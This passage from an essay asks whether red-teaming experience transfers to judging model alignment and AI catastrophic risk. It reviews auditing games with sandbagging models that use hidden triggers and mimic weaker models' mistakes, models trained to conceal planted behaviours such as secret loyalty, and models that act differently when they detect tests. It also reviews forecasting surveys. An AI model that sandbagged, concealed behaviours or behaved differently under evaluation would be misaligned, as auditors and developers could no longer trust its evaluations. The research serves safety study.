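Only a comparison with novices can show whether experience helps, and it would need many judgments. If practitioners judged 55 per cent of pairs correctly and novices 50 per cent, researchers would need about 1,560 independent judgments from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If practitioners judged 60 per cent correctly, about 390 from each group would be enough. Wen and colleagues collected 222 judgments from experts and none from novices.

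Practitioners in such a study should qualify by showing skill on a separate test, such as a red-teaming contest, rather than by years of use. A second group should be researchers who know the literature but seldom handle models. The novices should get a short briefing on known results, to separate the effect of practised skill from that of information. Everyone should give probabilities before the experiments run, and the experiments should include some with routine results and some with surprising ones.

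Many suitable questions already exist. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) draws pairs of competing ideas from public leaderboards. People could also answer the questions in *Alignment Forecasting* after reading the same 100 training examples that the simpler automated forecasters received. Researchers would need new experiments for the final test, because practitioners may remember published results. They could also tell a random half of each group the outcome after every prediction. If the novices who received this feedback caught up with the practitioners within an afternoon, experience would be a poor reason to prefer the practitioners' forecasts.

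## Does the skill carry over to judging alignment and catastrophic risk?

Someone could in principle judge whether a particular model is aligned by studying that model. The likelihood that AI will cause a catastrophe also depends on models that do not exist yet and on what companies and governments do with them. No known study has compared people who handle models well with novices on either question, so the available evidence comes from people with other kinds of expertise.

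### Finding the models that cheat

Researchers can test the first question with an auditing game, in which they train a flaw into a model and ask people who don't know the details to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier game by Marks and colleagues to study sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. For example, a model that could help with a cyberattack might deliberately fail a hacking test, and its developer might then release it with too few safeguards.

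Three or four builders prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which performed at full strength only when the prompt contained a hidden trigger. For one of them, the trigger was a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of four. The other three models did not sandbag, but the builders gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. One overused double negatives, and the other sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning.

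Three or four auditors then estimated how likely each model was to be sandbagging. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try any prompts they liked and use probes, which are simple detectors of signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They got no feedback on their estimates between phases.

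| Model | Truth | Auditors' estimate, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. If they had called every model honest, they would have been right about three. Their average squared error was 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, while answering "50 per cent" every time would have given 0.25. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their estimates, which would make these errors look worse. In their first report, the auditors were confident that only Cedar should be deployed.

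Much of the auditors' work in the first phase resembled red-teaming. It helped them once, when better prompts raised Oak's score on a hacking test by 8 points and made them suspicious. It also misled them, because they took the odd habits of honest models as signs of guilt. Cedar looked innocent because its builders had trained it to copy the mistakes of a smaller, honest model, so its wrong answers seemed to come from a lack of knowledge. The auditors would have made somewhat better predictions if they had relied on the probes, but they did not trust them enough.

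A much more mechanical method exposed Cedar. The auditors trained it on a single correct answer to a test question, and its scores jumped. This takes technical knowledge but little feel for how a model responds in conversation. The method was not foolproof, because the same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models. The auditors ran out of time to try it on Yew or on the hacking test where Oak was sandbagging. Later analysis suggests it would have corrected both verdicts.

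The study had only one team of auditors, so it could not compare people by experience. The auditors had developed most of their methods beforehand and had played a 40-hour practice game whose results they learned. The study shows that prepared people can fail a hard audit, but newcomers might have done even worse. The auditors also faced builders who were trying to fool them. A developer checking whether ordinary training has gone wrong usually has no such opponent.

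### The same flaw, planted in different ways

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created a much larger set of models for *AuditBench*, but had another model audit them. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

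The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It talked to a model, submitted ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and passed if any of them was right. It passed 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 per cent with the best of the extra tools. This tool used another model to write varied text openings, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format.

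The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. They trained half the models on invented documents that described it and the other half on conversations that demonstrated it. With the best tool, the agent passed about 85 per cent of the time on the models trained on documents and, judging from the overall rate, only about 31 per cent of the time on the others. Both halves covered the same behaviours, so the success rate in an auditing game depends partly on the training method.

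Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools turned up good evidence, but the agent used certain tools too little, had trouble telling useful results from noise, and sometimes failed to turn evidence into a hypothesis. Experience might reduce these kinds of mistakes in people, but nobody has tested this because no people audited the models.

### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

Auditing games, in which auditors look for a flaw planted in a model, provide feedback that alignment work normally lacks. An auditor who finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model can't tell whether she missed something. In a game, someone can reveal the answer, so a person could play many games and perhaps improve. Whether that improvement would be useful in real audits depends on how closely the games resemble them.

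Test audits and real audits differ in what the auditor knows at the start. Taylor and colleagues' auditors knew they were looking for sandbagging, and the AuditBench agent knew that every model had a hidden behaviour. In a real audit, there may be no flaw or several, and the auditor doesn't know in advance what kind. Someone who had practised only on AuditBench might learn to keep searching until she found something, which would be a bad habit when auditing a sound model.

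It is also unclear whether planted flaws are harder or easier to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their builders trained sandbagging directly into the models, so the models never had to reason about it. A model that decided on its own to underperform might be easier to catch because it revealed the plan in its written reasoning, or harder because it adapted to the auditors' methods. Training on a correct answer could also work better on a model that sandbags unless given a password than on one that has its own reasons to underperform.

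Emergent misalignment is closer to a natural flaw, because Betley and colleagues found it by accident. Such cases are rare, and once one is published, people know what to look for.

Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, so someone could compare practitioners with novices directly by having both groups audit the same models with the same tools and time. The set should include some models without a planted flaw, so that people who suspect every model lose points. If the practitioners did better on both kinds of planted flaw, that would be some reason to expect them to do better on flaws that nobody planted. If they did better only on the models trained on documents, the result would look more like skill at one kind of task.

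### A tournament on the end of the world

Nobody can yet check whether an estimate of catastrophic risk is right, so researchers have looked for indirect signs of whose estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They wrote forecasts, debated them in teams, and could win money for persuading others.

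The organisers classified people as experts by their publications and work history, which meas
 domain expertise, not skill at handling language models. The tournament also ended before ChatGPT was released, when hardly anyone could have had long practice with chatbots.

The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that "extinction" included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and few people changed their minds after months of discussion.

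People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Knowledge of AI can't explain greater worry about nuclear war, so a general outlook on how fragile the world is seems to have influenced all the answers. Recruitment may also have added to the difference between the groups. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in such risks, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

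Very small probabilities are also hard to express. When the organisers surveyed the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities, but the tournament did not test this.

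The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI to find out why such disagreements last. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

### Does short-term accuracy predict anything about long-term risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that short-term accuracy had close to zero correlation with estimates of each long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Accuracy was measured on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. If the more accurate forecasters had tended to agree about long-term risk, their view would deserve extra weight.

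This result makes it harder to use a three-year forecasting record to identify whose views about the century to trust. It is weaker evidence that short-term forecasting and judging long-term risk are unrelated abilities. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, which left little difference between the groups to correlate with anything else. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Even a strong correlation would only have shown what accurate forecasters believed about the long term, since nobody knows which belief is right.

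The groups did differ on the questions about AI. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome. The first three rows cover tests of language models on competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
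| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated AI progress, but the experts were less wrong. The experts may have understood AI better, but some of their advantage may have come from a general tendency among experts to expect progress in their own field. Green technology experts, who were different people, also expected faster progress in their field than superforecasters did, and progress there was slow. By 2024, machines were capturing 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while the median forecast had been 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

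Excessive caution in forecasts of progress can also be detected sooner than excessive boldness. Someone who says that an event is unlikely before 2030 can be proved wrong in 2025, while someone who says that it will happen by 2030 can't be proved wrong until 2030 is over.

Across all the subjects, most individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Predicting that a trend will continue requires no experience with language models, so a practitioner who claims foresight should have to beat both that rule and the public.

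### The 2026 expert panel

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 solved 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was probably greatly underestimating progress. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, about three more than the forecast for 2026.

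The panel's second miss became apparent even sooner. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task models would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. Superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group on this measure. They expected models to reach eight hours in 2028, while the experts expected 2030.

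Forecasters have not always been so far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was about right on two tests, fairly close on two others, and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which tested hacking. Some of the forecasters who guessed too low had relied on how hard the test looked instead of extending the existing trend. A red-teamer who had just watched a model struggle with similar tasks could easily have made the same mistake.

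Errors about AI progress matter because people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe depend on the progress they expect. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as more than 10 per cent of the people alive dying within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's answers.

| By the end of | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
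|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose an expert accepts these figures and gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance and slow progress the remaining 80 per cent. Her overall estimate for 2100 should be 3.6 per cent (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10). If she learns that she misjudged progress and raises the chance of rapid progress to 60 per cent, her estimate should rise to 6.8 per cent. Hands-on experience could help here if it made people better at judging how fast models were improving. But the developers METR studied misjudged how much AI sped up even their own work. Correcting estimates of the speed of progress would also leave most of the 170-fold disagreement between the concerned and sceptical groups in place.

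Some feedback may arrive before a catastrophe, though much more slowly than feedback on a jailbreak. The panel also considered a smaller event in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens, a 50 per cent chance that it happens by 2035.

### What people who know AI believe

Professional experience with AI has not produced agreement about its dangers. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5 per cent and their mean as 16.2 per cent. The mean is far higher because some researchers gave much higher estimates than the median. People who had chosen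 to attend an event on the subject at Harvard answered a similar question before it began, and their mean was 50.5 per cent, so the average depends heavily on who is surveyed.

The range among prominent individuals is even wider. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which compiles its figures from other lists, puts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 per cent, the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20, and Yann LeCun, another pioneer, below 0.01. Some of the spread arises because they don't all mean the same thing by "doom". Even so, Hinton and LeCun both have decades of experience building the kind of system that language models are based on, and their estimates differ at least a thousandfold, so they can't both be close. Long experience doesn't guarantee a good estimate, though it could still make one more likely.

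The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on more than 4,000 researchers who described in their own words what worried them most about AI, and suggests that for most of them it was not an existential threat. This gives a different impression from the 2023 survey, but the two are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about fraud or surveillance next year.

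No known survey relates skill at handling models to estimates of risk. In the closest one, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning how well they knew various ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. People who knew this idea better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, with a correlation of −.23. Only 15 per cent of people who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

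Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. But the correlation between knowing the research and worrying about AI is weak, accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Only about one in ten of those invited to the survey replied. Judging by the published percentages, only seven or eight respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through a fellowship on AI safety.

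The survey also included a small experiment, which is better evidence about cause. Field randomly assigned people to read one of four short texts, including an explanation of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that avoided the subject of existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the reading had an effect. Reading one text for a few minutes is a weak treatment, but if missing information were the main cause of scepticism, the texts might have changed more minds.

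People who are more skilled with models might even be less concerned about the risks. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts than the others, and engineers and researchers in industry were the most likely to think the risks were overstated. But familiarity with the concepts in the survey, such as Markov random fields, is not the same as skill at red-teaming.

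### What red-teaming shares with judging risk

Red-teaming has a good deal in common with judging a model's alignment and much less with estimating the risk of catastrophe, so Thorndike and Woodworth's test of shared elements suggests that the skill would carry over better to judging alignment.

| | Red-teaming | Judging whether a model is aligned | Estimating catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
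| What settles the question | One harmful reply | The model's behaviour everywhere, including in situations nobody has tried | Events over many decades |
| When the answer comes | Within seconds | Sometimes never | Decades from now, or too late |
| Which model | The one being tested | The one being tested | Mostly models that do not exist yet |
| Other useful knowledge | Known attacks and defences | How the model was trained and how it works inside | Politics, economics, weapons and the speed of progress |

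Red-teaming a model and judging whether it is aligned can draw on the same knowledge of how it responds to pressure. Both also benefit from the habit of looking for failures instead of trying to confirm that all is well. But a red-teamer needs to find only one failure, whereas someone who judges a model aligned is claiming that serious failures are absent or very rare.

Suppose a red-teamer makes 1,000 varied attempts and never gets a harmful reply. If each attempt had a 0.3 per cent chance of success, she would still see 1,000 failures in a row about one time in 20 (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is 0.05). She therefore can't confidently rule out a 0.3 per cent rate of harmful replies, which would mean 3,000 in a million conversations if those conversations resemble her tests.

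Estimating the risk of catastrophe involves several judgments, and red-teaming is relevant to only some of them. A hypothetical forecaster might give an 80 per cent chance that AI far more capable than people arrives this century, a 20 per cent chance that it is then badly misaligned, and a 20 per cent chance that this leads to catastrophe. The product is 3.2 per cent. A red-teamer's experience is relevant mainly to the second number, and if it led her to double that number, the estimate would rise to 6.4 per cent. But reasonable people could put the last number anywhere from 1 to 60 per cent, and with the other two unchanged, the estimate could then be anywhere from 0.16 to 9.6 per cent. The last number depends on governments, armies and infrastructure, which a superforecaster with a good record in geopolitics may know more about than she does.

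### The arguments for and against transfer

People who think the skill carries over can argue that practice corrects false beliefs about models. Someone who has often seen a model ignore a rule after a small change of wording is unlikely to accept a safety plan that relies on giving the model rules. She also knows that a model can do a hard task and fail an easy one. Field quotes the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who describes an "engineering" approach to AI safety in which researchers start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. On this view, people who have never worked with a model will tend to worry about the wrong things.

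A person can lose a false belief about models without learning what to believe instead. Hinton and LeCun presumably both know that models break rules, yet they disagree about catastrophic risk. Practice can also leave people with false beliefs, such as Annotator 3's rule about informal language. Someone who sees models make silly mistakes all day may conclude that they will never be dangerous, and the experts' forecasts suggest that even well-informed people are slow to account for future improvements.

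Practitioners may also be the first to notice when something is wrong. A vague sense that a model is behaving strangely could be a real skill, as it was for the neonatal nurses. But auditors in the sandbagging game noticed plenty of strange behaviour and most of it was harmless, which is a reason not to trust this sense very far. A practitioner could object that the builders planted those oddities to fool people, and that strange behaviour in an ordinary model is more likely to indicate a problem. She may be right, but to show it she would need a record of all her suspicions, including the ones that proved unfounded.

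The plainest objection to transfer is that nobody gets feedback on catastrophe. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition require feedback, and a civilisation that has suffered one AI catastrophe may not get to try again. Defenders of transfer can answer that parts of the problem do give feedback. People can find out within a year whether a defence held, how quickly models improved, or whether a new training method made models deceptive. They could become good at judging those parts and combine the answers. This is reasonable, but no one can score how well they combine them, and the tournament, the only attempt so far to connect short-term accuracy with long-term views, found no connection.

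A second objection is that future systems may differ from today's in ways that matter. Steinhardt contrasts the engineering approach with a "philosophy" approach, which considers very advanced systems directly and is willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones. If the danger comes from abilities that no model yet has, such as deceiving its developers reliably for months, then years spent with current models may teach little about it. Practitioners can reply that models have so far changed in steps, and that experience with one has often helped somewhat with the next. Most of the expert readers, for example, coped with the change to o1-pro. Practitioners can also argue that thought experiments have the same weakness to a greater degree, since philosophers get no feedback at all. The disagreement is partly about how AI will develop, and anyone who expects gradual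 change should give practitioners' judgment more weight than someone who expects a sudden break.

The third objection applies even to models that already exist. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can recognise when someone is evaluating them and behave differently as a result. A red-teamer mainly sees a model during tests. If it behaves well whenever it detects a test, her experience will lead her to think it is safer than it is. More experience will only make her more confident, much as it did for Hogarth's typhoid physician.

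A practitioner might argue that she is the person most likely to catch a model that misbehaves only when a conversation does not look like a test, because she knows what the model's ordinary conversations look like. Researchers could test this claim by planting the behaviour in some models and checking whether experienced red-teamers find it more often than newcomers do.
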